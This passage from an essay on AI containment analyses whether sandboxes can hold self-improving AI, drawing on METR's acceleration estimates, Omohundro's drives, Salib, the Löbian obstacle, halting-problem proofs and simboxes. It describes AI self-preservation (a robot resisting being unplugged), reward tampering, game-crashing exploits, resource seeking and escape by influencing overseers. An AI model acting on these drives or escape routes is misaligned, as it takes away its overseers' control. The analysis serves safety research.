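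METR based its public estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate their later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. It estimated a factor of about two for well-specified tasks and wrote that it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

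The choice of models also matters. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos with otherwise no change of pace, though progress could look that way to someone who saw only the public models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It had to guess because nobody could run Anthropic without AI for comparison. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

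Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's word for one of its most important findings, that no clear bottleneck stood in the way of further acceleration. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam called the redactions irresponsible.

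There is some reason to think the estimate does not just reflect METR's pessimism. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, though Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

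### Longer tasks and more discoveries

METR's other main measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported is a time horizon. It means that the model fails half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, though when it succeeds it may finish much more quickly than a person would.

METR noted in January 2026 that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 10 a year. The doubling time has roughly halved, but this isn't good independent support for METR's factor of two at Anthropic, because the set of tasks has changed and the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks METR includes. Some of the acceleration must also come from reinforcement learning on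 problems that a computer can mark, which would have improved coding whether or not AI had helped with the development.

The longest horizons are much less certain than the trend. In January METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

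The November tests also included work that is hard to grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

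Another approach is to look at what people have discovered with AI's help. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush did this in an August note for METR, using public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. Discoveries are a better measure of research than lines of code, but a higher rate of mathematical proofs would show that AI is useful to mathematicians, not that it speeds up AI research. New algorithms are closer to self-improvement, but only if AI developers can use them.

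### What a sealed sandbox would leave out

There is now strong evidence that AI can improve AI. Experiments had already shown this with small agents that rewrote their own tools, and the company data show it in the development of leading models. But the companies provide their AI with a great deal that it would not have in a sealed sandbox.

AI companies supply the computing power. OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents spend up to $23,000 a day on them, according to Udinmwen. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. Anthropic expects that if AI took over its own development completely, the pace would depend on how much computing power it had and how quickly it found more efficient methods. A sealed AI could speed up its development only by finding more efficient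 methods.

The companies can also collect fresh data, and their staff choose the problems and catch mistakes. With all of these advantages, Anthropic's progress became about twice as fast over roughly a year. If the same doubling applied to algorithmic efficiency, which METR's index does not measure separately, a thousandfold gain would still take just under two years, which is far too slow to count as a fast take-off.

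Some of the individual experiments would work in a sandbox, though. Speeding up training code takes only a processor, a small model and a way to time the result. The agents studying weak supervisors needed more computation, but they designed their experiments without further human direction once they had the problem and the scoring rules. These results support the second premise of the argument, at least for problems with a reliable test.

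TasteVal is especially relevant because a sandbox limits the computing power available for experiments. An AI that uses this computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts can learn as much from a given machine as they could from one 2.3 times as large. If the AI's efficiency kept doubling every three months, it would be about 37 times that of the experts after a year. But the past improvement came from successive new models, which companies trained on their own clusters. An AI in a sealed sandbox would have to produce its successors on the hardware it already had.

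The measurements also suggest that self-improvement is hard to notice while it is happening. METR had eleven weeks, the company's cooperation and more than two years of data, but could not confidently distinguish a speed-up of 1.3 times from one of 3 times. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. People running a sandbox would know exactly how much hardware and data the AI had, but they might have only a few days of test scores from a new kind of system and no earlier models to compare it with.

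## Would an AI have reason to improve itself or look outside?

AI systems at companies speed up AI research because people tell them to. The fourth premise of the argument against sandboxes is that an AI would have its own reasons to become more capable and take an interest in the host world.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that nearly any capable AI would have reason to improve itself and to look outside. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagined a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot would have reason to pursue other things that serve this goal. Staying switched on would help because an unplugged robot wins no more games. More computing power would help it choose better moves, and a better search algorithm would help in every later game.

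*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them". The drive to acquire resources leads to a drive to explore, because useful resources might be anywhere. This would give an AI in a sandbox a reason to look outside.

An AI may have reason to improve itself because it does the work once and benefits for as long as it runs. Suppose the robot wins half its games and has time for 10,000 more. If it gives up 100 games to work on its algorithm and then wins 60 per cent of the rest, it gets 5,940 wins instead of 5,000. But if it has time for only 200 games, the same work leaves it with 60 wins instead of 100. The drive to self-improve therefore depends on how far ahead the AI's goal extends.

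### What the drives assume

Omohundro assumed that the system chooses actions to achieve a goal and can foresee some of their effects, including the effects of changing itself. He said he didn't care what the goal was or how the system worked.

Omohundro supported this picture with a theorem from economics that an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it maximises the expected value of some measure of success. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend all their money travelling in circles. He expected a self-improving AI to find and remove such inconsistencies.

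But the theorem requires only that preferences be consistent, not that they concern the distant future. A system that cares only about answering the present question well can have consistent preferences and no use for a faster processor next year.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critique from Utrecht University, objects that a chess program searches only the space of chess, so describing it as wanting to win may be helpful but doesn't give it any interest in electricity. This is true of AlphaZero, whose search looks ahead only through legal moves. Omohundro's robot needs a much broader understanding of the world, including that it can be unplugged and that its own actions can affect whether this happens.

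Some goals also work against the drives. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. And people don't single-mindedly pursue one fixed goal, which is presumably why *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) lists "the messy case of human motivations" among four possible weaknesses of the theory.

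Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called Omohundro's arguments "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical". The arguments are most convincing for an AI that makes long plans and has a goal it can never fully achieve. Builders can try to avoid both, for example by giving the AI short tasks and wiping its memory between them, but they can't be sure that training produces the goal they intended.

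### A better successor might be a rival

Omohundro noticed that if an AI accidentally changes its goals while rewriting itself, its future versions may work against everything it now values. He concluded that an AI would study itself carefully before making changes. The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks it would usually decide not to make them.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, turned the usual case for fearing AI into a reason for AI to fear its own successors. (He uses words such as "fear" loosely, for a system that acts as if it were afraid.) His argument has six premises:

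1. A system can be highly capable and have almost any goal.
2. Survival and resources help with almost any goal, so a stronger system with different goals threatens a weaker one.
3. It is hard to give a stronger system the goals one wants it to have.
4. This is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.
5. An AI will probably recognise the danger before it learns how to build a better AI, and will learn that before it can pass on its goals reliably.
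6. AIs that don't want to improve themselves can cooperate to avoid it, even if they compete with one another.

The first three are the standard reasons for thinking that advanced AI threatens humanity, and Salib takes them as given. The fourth may still hold even though an AI could copy its own objective into its successor, because the objective that people use in training may not be the goal that an AI learns.

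Salib imagines an AI that people reward for making paper clips. It learns to make them by bending metal, and comes to value this bending for its own sake. It then trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is faster, and comes to value casting. The successor is better by the original objective, but the first AI sees it as a rival that uses up metal in the wrong way. The first AI can't easily copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

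He cites an experiment in which something like this happened. Researchers trained an AI to open chests, each of which used up a key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

For the fifth premise, Salib considers the six orders in which an AI could acquire three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so and to pass on its goals. If it can pass on its goals before it recognises the danger, it never has a reason to stop. In the other three orders it pauses, either at the start or partway through. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest ability to acquire, since most people can understand it but very few can improve the best AI, and nobody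 has yet solved the problem of passing on goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He showed that a paper-clip AI may refrain from developing greater power because it would face the same control problem that people face with AI. According to Salib, the model assumed that the AI could improve only by building narrower systems that specialise in gaining power, and that it couldn't solve the problem of passing on its goals.

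### What the argument leaves out

Salib's argument applies only to improvements that might change the AI's goals, and many carry no such risk. It gives an AI no reason to avoid speeding up one of its sorting routines, for example, or adding editing tools like those that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents gave themselves.

Salib discusses two other changes that might seem safe. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but if each copy's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, the copies are competitors. It could also run on faster hardware. He grants that this is less risky, but points out that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. He adds that a mind running much faster might develop different priorities. In a sealed sandbox, the AI couldn't get new hardware.

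His argument applies most strongly to retraining, which is also likely to bring the largest gains. A sandboxed AI that refused to retrain itself but was willing to rewrite its tools would be limited to the kind of self-improvement that has so far levelled off in experiments.

An AI could also test a successor before relying on it, by keeping a backup, giving the successor little computing power and watching what it did. The original AI would then be sandboxing a system more capable than itself, and would have to decide how far to trust the sandbox.

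An AI that can reliably pass on its goals has no such problem, but those goals need not be good for people. A simple goal in readable code might be much easier to preserve than one a neural network has learned. Salib's argument is therefore more reassuring about today's language models than about a program like the "seed AI" Yudkowsky imagined in 2001, which has an explicit design that it can inspect.

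The argument only requires an AI to care about what happens after the change, not about its own survival. The metal-bending AI might accept its own destruction if its successor bent more metal. If an AI cares only about the task in front of it, a successor's later behaviour gives it no reason to hold back. Such an AI has less reason to improve itself, but it might do so carelessly if a better version would finish the task.

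Even a cautious AI might risk building a successor that may not share its goal if it expected people to replace it. Suppose it thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of remaining in use and achieving its goal. Its goal would be more likely to be achieved if it built a successor with a 30 per cent chance of both sharing the goal and achieving it.

The largest gap in Salib's argument is that people can tell an AI to do the research. Salib recognised this as a serious danger, but he meant narrow tools with no awareness of their situation, and he didn't count their work as self-improvement in the relevant sense. The AI systems of 2026 don't fit that description. They can explain why a more capable AI might be dangerous, yet they write most of Anthropic's code and design experiments for training better models. METR's measurements show no plateau so far. This doesn't refute Salib's prediction, since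 the AIs haven't been free to choose whether to do this work, but it means that an AI in a sandbox may improve AI without any motive of its own, simply because its operators set it that task.

### Can a program prove that its successor is safe?

A cautious AI might require a proof that its successor will act well. The Gödel machine works this way, but in 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with this approach, which they called the Löbian obstacle.

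Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show where it arises. Their agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted part of the program suggests alternatives, and the agent accepts one only if it comes with a proof in some formal theory $T$ that it is at least as good as the default. One suggestion could be to become a new agent that checks its actions in the same way, using the same theory.

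Let $\varphi(a)$ be the statement that action $a$ is at least as good as the new agent's default, and let $\Box\varphi(a)$ mean that $T$ proves this statement. The old agent reasons as follows:

1. The new agent's code shows that it will depart from its default only if it finds a proof of $\varphi(a)$. So if it takes some other action $a$, then $\Box\varphi(a)$ is true.
2. If $T$ proves $\varphi(a)$, then $\varphi(a)$ is true. In symbols, $\Box\varphi(a) \to \varphi(a)$.
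3. Therefore whatever the new agent does will be at least as good as its default.

$T$ can't prove the second step in general, although it looks harmless. By Löb's theorem, if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. The old agent can therefore trust a proof of $\varphi(a)$ only if it can prove $\varphi(a)$ itself. To trust the new agent whatever it chose, the old agent would have to prove in advance that every possible action, including the disastrous ones, was at least as good as the default.

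The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same kind of self-reference as a quine. It constructs a sentence $\psi$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.

- If $T$ proves $\psi$, it also proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$. It can check its own proof of $\psi$, so it proves $\Box\psi$ too, and therefore $\varphi$. $T$ can carry out this reasoning itself, which means that it proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
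- Now suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Combining the two gives $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
- But this is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$. It therefore proves $\Box\psi$, and so $\varphi$.

If $\varphi$ is a falsehood such as $0 = 1$, then $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ amounts to the claim that $T$ is consistent. The theorem then becomes Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

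The problem also arises outside theories of arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which researchers use to model agents in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. It proposes two logics that avoid this.

Simply telling the agent to trust its successors doesn't work either. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that it can wait, because its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

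One partial solution is for an agent to start with a strong theory, $T_7$, which proves that a slightly weaker one, $T_6$, is trustworthy, and so on down to $T_0$, but the agent can then rewrite itself only seven times. Fallenstein and Soares also describe an endless series of theories, each of which can prove the next trustworthy, though only for a restricted class of statements, which can include "The AI does not destroy the world before time $t$."

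Most practical systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, don't need a solution, because they don't require a proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from the fact that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They prove that, under strong assumptions, an agent that maximises expected value never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption comes close to requiring that the agent know how good its later choices will be before it knows what they are. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be without knowing the move.

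The paper's result doesn't show that an AI would turn down a faster algorithm. In the paper's model, an agent has all the time it needs to think, and changing how it thinks makes no difference unless that changes what it does. Real AI systems improve themselves largely because their time to think is limited.

The Löbian obstacle is a reason to doubt that an AI could be certain about its successors. It would stop an AI from improving itself if the AI insisted on certainty, but an AI might accept much less, as most people do when they upgrade their software. The obstacle might even slow the most careful AI systems without slowing the careless ones.

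### A goal that refers only to a toy world

An AI might improve itself and still have no reason to look outside. One proposal for achieving this is to give it a goal that refers only to events in a toy world. The rules of such a world can be written as

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t$ is the AI's action and $F$ is the law of physics that people have invented. The goal is to make some score $U(s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_N)$ as high as possible. For example, the AI might have to build the strongest possible bridge from simulated beams, and people could then study its design.

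On this proposal, the toy world is a mathematical object, and the computer only calculates what happens in it. If someone tampers with a calculator so that it shows 7 + 5 = 13, the sum is still 12. Likewise, changing the computer's memory so that the bridge appears stronger wouldn't make it stronger under the rules $F$. An AI with this goal could know that it was in a simulation, and even a good deal about the people running it, and still find nothing in the host world that would raise its score. The first premise of the argument against sandboxes would then be true and the fourth false.

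One objection is that the AI might want the host world's computing power. A faster computer wouldn't change the laws of the toy world, but it might help the AI find a better bridge. Defenders of the proposal can answer that the mathematical object should also include the AI, with a fixed amount of computation for each step. Giving the program more computation would then create a different AI instead of helping this one. This answer is consistent, but it requires the AI to care about what it would do on its original hardware, and nobody knows how to train a system to care specifically about that.

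The difficulty is much like the one in Salib's paper clip example. Developers train an AI with a number that the host computer calculates and stores. As long as the simulation runs correctly, a strong bridge and a high number always go together, so training can't distinguish an AI that values strong bridges from one that values high numbers. The difference appears only if the AI can change the number directly.

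Omohundro gave the same warning about his chess robot, which has no need to play chess if its goal is to increase the register that counts its wins. His remedy was to define the goal by what people want to happen in the world. The proposal applies this remedy to an invented world, but the AI still has to learn which of the two it should care about.

A program can also exploit its simulation without any idea of an outside world. Salib describes AIs that played video games and lost points for getting killed. They found complicated sequences of actions that crashed the game just before they would have lost. The rules they faced were whatever the software did, including its bugs. Builders who write down $F$ on paper may program something slightly different.

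An AI that understands its situation could also take "the toy world" in its goal to mean the simulation on this particular machine rather than the mathematics behind it. Switching off the machine would then destroy the bridge, so the electricity supply would matter to the AI. Both interpretations fit everything the AI has experienced in the simulation, and neither is obviously more natural.

The proposal is most convincing for systems with a narrow range of actions and little understanding of computers. It also works better for abstract problems such as proofs than for engineering, where people need the toy world to resemble ours. A bridge design that scores well might be useless because it violates a requirement people thought too obvious to write down.

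Recursive self-improvement makes it harder to confine an AI's goal to the toy world. AlphaZero could ignore the computer it ran on because it only had to choose moves. But to make its own code faster, an AI has to think about processors and memory, and treat the machine it runs on as something its actions can change. The ability to redesign itself, which makes the second and third premises plausible, therefore also makes the AI more likely to try to optimise the host computer.

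## How much safety does a sandbox give at each speed of take-off?

A sandbox could still hold an AI even if the first four premises of the argument are true, so that the AI has worked out that it is in a sandbox, has improved itself quickly with what it found there, and has some reason to affect the host world. The fifth premise is that a barrier adequate for the first version of an AI will be inadequate for the last. Whether this is true depends on the kind of barrier.

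Some barriers don't get weaker as the system behind them gets more intelligent. A child who has learned the right replies at noughts and crosses will never lose, even to a superintelligence, because there is no winning move to find. But in chess, strong players regularly win from positions that weaker players thought were safe. The fifth premise is plausible for sandboxes where a more intelligent system could find a way out that the designers missed, but false for any sandbox that has no way out.

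### A sandbox with no exit

The usual proposal for building the second kind is formal verification, which means writing down exactly what a piece of software must do and then proving that it does this, usually with a computer checking each step. Verifying a sandbox would not require anyone to predict the AI. Suppose the software around the AI passes on a single "yes" or "no" each week. A proof that it never passes on anything else covers every program anyone could put inside, and it remains valid however many times the program rewrites itself.

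*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, mentions a verified operating system as one of the successes of software verification. The software for a yes-or-no sandbox could be much simpler than an operating system.

A proof of this kind applies to a description of the machine, and the real machine may differ from the description. The builders may also have left something important out of their list of what the software must do. A more intelligent AI would be more likely to find such a mistake, but greater intelligence doesn't create one. The fifth premise therefore holds only if the builders made an error that the first version of the AI would miss and a later one would find.

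If the builders could justifiably be 95 per cent sure that there was no error, the chance of the AI getting through the barrier would be at most 5 per cent, however intelligent it became. That is far more protection than the "approximately zero extra defense" claimed in the EURISKO discussion. The sceptic in that discussion would presumably doubt that anyone could be that sure, and nobody has much experience of estimating what a far more intelligent system would overlook.

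### Sealed or useful

Even a perfectly sealed sandbox has a drawback, which the philosopher David Chalmers came to see as decisive. In a 2009 talk, he proposed a "leakproof singularity", in which people would create AI in simulated worlds that nothing could leave. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about the talk, he considered this the most plausible and safest route to greatly superhuman AI. He thought that programming such an AI directly would be "really hard" and that simulated evolution was more likely to work.

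Chalmers was less hopeful when he published the argument in 2010. He now thought a truly leakproof singularity would be impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI is of no use to people unless they can at least observe it, and what they observe affects what they do. People would also decide whether to give the AI more access to the host world, and an AI that understood them could influence that decision. Chalmers therefore wanted to limit the information going in as well as out, although he accepted that the design of the simulated world would give the AI some information.

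He concluded that a virtual world almost certainly couldn't hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave. He still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, when they would almost certainly be safer than giving an AI a body in our world. He also thought that limited computing power might restrain an intelligence explosion inside a virtual world, and that people could slow the simulation down while they decided what to do.

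Chalmers's objection applies even if the sandbox works as designed. If an AI produces plans for a bridge and someone builds it, the AI has affected the world without escaping the sandbox, and people's safety then depends on whether they understood the plans.

One way to measure the problem is to count the possible outputs. A single yes-or-no answer has two, so people can decide beforehand what to do in each case. Ten such answers have 1,024 possible combinations, and a one-megabyte computer program has $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions. But even a short answer can do harm. If a health ministry asks whether a vaccine is safe, a wrong answer could affect millions of people.

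The safety of a sandbox depends less on the speed of take-off than on whether people can check the output without trusting the AI. A simple program can check every line of a mathematical proof, even one that is thousands of pages long, and anyone can check the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them together. But people have to test a new cancer treatment on patients, and some of its effects may take years to appear. A sandbox is therefore safest for work that people can check mechanically, and much less safe for medicine or engineering, where they would probably most like an AI's help.

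### What the halting problem rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* that perfect containment is impossible even in theory. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the outside world when there is reason to predict it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise.

Such a strategy needs a procedure, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, that takes any program $R$ and any input $D$ and always answers correctly whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm humans. Their proof that no such procedure exists is short:

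1. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where it can do no harm, and then does something harmful.
2. The new program harms humans if $T$ eventually finishes, and does nothing harmful if $T$ runs for ever.
3. Anyone who had the procedure $\text{Harm}$ could therefore apply it to the new program to find out whether $T$ finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question for every program and input. This is the halting problem. So $\text{Harm}$ can't exist.

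Turing's result depends on self-reference, as quines do. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for AI. For any verifier that always gives a verdict on whether a program will behave well, one can write a program that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. The verifier is wrong about that program, so it can't be right about all programs.

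This reasoning is correct, but it only rules out a method that works for every possible program. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Likewise, anyone can predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so predicting it would mean predicting every program. CSER answers that an AI that can run any program won't necessarily do so. A person with a pencil and enough paper could work through any program too, but people mostly do things for reasons that others can understand. Builders could also design an AI not to run arbitrary programs.

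The paper's conclusion is more modest than its title. Alfonseca and colleagues write that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem, and that at best people would have to accept an error rate that could be as small as they liked but not zero. People accept such risks with all their other software.

The result is also limited by its definition of containment, which requires a sandbox to stop every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A sandbox that lets nothing out doesn't meet this definition, because it blocks harmless actions too, but it needs no procedure for predicting harm, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The theorem rules out only a perfect filter, which leaves a tradeoff between sealing a sandbox and keeping it useful.

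A reader of an early draft made a similar point by imagining a world in which the only way to harm humans is to press a big red button. No procedure could tell, for every computer connected to the button, whether that computer would press it. But people could still build a useful computer with no connection to the button. The reader added that real machines are hard to isolate so completely, a practical problem that the proof doesn't address.

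Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that works. It requires a program that always finishes within a fixed number of steps, which a sandbox can guarantee by stopping the program at the limit. A second program then checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The halting problem doesn't arise, because nobody has to predict what the first program will do. They acknowledge that the hard part is writing the second program. It would have to recognise a harmful bridge design, for example, and nobody can define harm well enough to program that.

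### Does a proof survive self-improvement?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends this kind of result to programs that rewrite themselves. He proves that no general procedure can determine whether a program known to be safe now will still be safe after its next rewrite. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe rather than to safety itself. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does, and he regards such a system as no longer a general intelligence.

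The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than this, so it doesn't prove the fifth premise. Suppose a program prints one number, each rewrite raises that number by one, and the program counts as safe if it doesn't print 13. If it starts at 20, we can prove that it will always be safe, even though it never stops changing. A general procedure for checking safety may still be impossible, because the same process could start from another program whose output nobody can predict.

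Gumbau Mezquita's theorem is also about the AI, which changes, while the software around it stays the same. A proof about a yes-or-no sandbox would therefore still hold for the thousandth version of the AI, but nobody could guarantee that this version would answer as honestly as the first.

### Testing an AI that has never heard of computers

If a sandbox can't make a superintelligence both safe and useful, people might use sandboxes to test weaker systems before they build a strong one. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes testing AI designs in simulated worlds called simboxes. Cannell expects human-level AI to resemble the brain and learn from experience, so its knowledge would depend on the world it learns in.

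The inhabitants of a simbox would live in a historical or fantasy world and have no concept of computers or simulations. Cannell compares them to a genius born in a village around 400 BCE, who might at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato, but would more likely become a farmer. Magic would replace technology, to test whether the agents could master a complicated system that gave them power. Human judges would watch from outside and score how well each agent treated the others, but the agents would never see the scores.

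In one possible final test, the winning agent chooses between ruling the world forever and giving up its life to bring back all the agents who have died. The test is worthless if the agent expects a reward for choosing well, so Cannell wants to avoid worlds whose inhabitants believe in a god who judges them after death. He thinks this is harder than stopping the agents from discovering they are in a simulation.

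He argues that all this need not cost much more than ordinary development. A company that needs $N$ training runs to find a good design could do them all in simulations, then train the winning design once more outside. That makes $N + 1$ runs, so a company that needed 20 would pay about 5 per cent more. In the comments on the post, he estimated that the extra run would take at most about $10^{25}$ operations and cost less than $10 million.

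Cannell's estimate assumes that an AI can learn as well in an invented world as from modern data. A reader objected that developers would lose everything civilisation has written down and would have to simulate the long process that produced it. Cannell replied that he was thinking of agents that learn by acting in a world, like the ones that learned to play video games. His assumption may be right for a future kind of AI, but the estimate doesn't apply to today's leading systems, which depend on human writing.

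Another difficulty is that the extra run produces a new AI, which has the same design as the agents that passed the tests but develops in a different world. One reader supported such tests but worried that the same code might produce a well-behaved AI in the simulation and a dangerous one outside.

Recursive self-improvement makes this worse. The reader who objected to the cost estimate asked what would happen if an agent in a fantasy world brewed a potion that made it twice as intelligent. The designers could give the agent more computing power but not a better learning algorithm, because they would already be using the best one they knew. An AI outside the simulation might discover a better algorithm and apply it to itself, and nobody would have tested how the improved AI behaves.

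Cannell doubted that much better algorithms exist, because he thinks the brain is already close to the limit of efficiency. If they do exist, he suggested, developers could add each one to a new simulation and use agents that had passed earlier tests to help with the research. In *Blog post review*, a response to the proposal on LessWrong, the reviewer expected a very good AI programmer to get a lot more intelligence out of the same computing power, and hoped instead that people could limit how fast an AI improves during testing.

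Cannell's answer is reasonable if new algorithms arrive slowly enough for people to test each one, but if they arrive in a single weekend, the test results apply to a version of the AI that has already been replaced.

### How much can change between two reviews?

The table assumes that people review a sandboxed AI every two weeks and that its capability grows at a steady rate between reviews. For slow growth, it uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, which doubled about every 3.6 months. The other rows show faster rates. The last column shows how long the sandbox would last if it could hold an AI up to ten times as capable as the present one.

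| Time for capability to double | Growth between fortnightly reviews | Time to use up a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9 per cent | 12 months |
| 1 month | 38 per cent | 3.3 months |
| 1 week | 4-fold | 23 days |
| 1 day | 16,000-fold | 3.3 days |

If people review the AI every two weeks, it changes little between reviews at the slowest rate of take-off. If its capability doubles every day, that makes fourteen doublings between reviews, and the reviewers would return to an AI $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ times as capable as the one they had studied.

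A simple condition shows when regular reviews are enough. Let $T$ be the doubling time, $m$ the safety margin (ten in the table), $R$ the time between reviews and $D$ the time people need to understand a problem and stop the AI. In the worst case, growth begins just after a review, so the sandbox holds if

$$T \log_2 m > R + D.$$

With a tenfold margin, fortnightly reviews and a week to respond, the doubling time $T$ has to be more than about 6.3 days. A week is just long enough, but a day is far too short. A bigger margin doesn't help much with daily doubling, because after three weeks the sandbox would have to hold an AI two million times as capable as the one its builders tested.

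The forecasts that worry many researchers fall near the middle of this range. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports on a white paper by a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton and the chief scientist of OpenAI. In one of the paper's scenarios, a year's progress happens within weeks. At METR's rate, a year's progress is about a tenfold increase. If that took four weeks, capability would more than triple between fortnightly reviews, and a tenfold margin would last four weeks, one week longer than people needed. The group considers such an explosion far from certain, but warns that once it starts, "the window for action may close".

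A weakness of these calculations is that nobody knows how to measure $m$, because nobody knows how capable an AI a given sandbox can hold. If a sandbox had no mistakes in it, $m$ would be infinite and the speed of take-off wouldn't affect the barrier, but $m$ could already be less than 1 for a sandbox with an obvious mistake.

The calculations also assume that the AI keeps running between reviews. The operators could run it for an hour and then pause it until they had finished reviewing it. Even if its capability doubled with every day of running time, it would grow by only 3 per cent in that hour, which is less than the slowest AI in the table grows in a fortnight. A cap on computing power has a similar effect. The sealed sandbox proposed in the EURISKO discussion relied on such pauses. They are a good answer to the claim that people could never keep up.

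Pausing also delays the AI's useful work, though. An AI that ran for one hour a fortnight would need 48 weeks to do 24 hours of work. A company whose competitors ran their systems day and night would find this hard to accept. Pauses also fail if an AI can make most of its progress within a single session, as it might in a take-off that lasts only hours.

### What slow take-off restores

Unlike a fast take-off, a slow one gives the people running a sandbox warnings from the weaker versions that Christiano expected to come first, and time for repairs. Suppose each fortnightly review has a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular mistake in the sandbox. If a tenfold margin lasts a year, there will be 26 reviews before it runs out, with a 94 per cent chance that at least one finds the mistake. If the margin lasts 3.3 days, it will probably run out before the first review.

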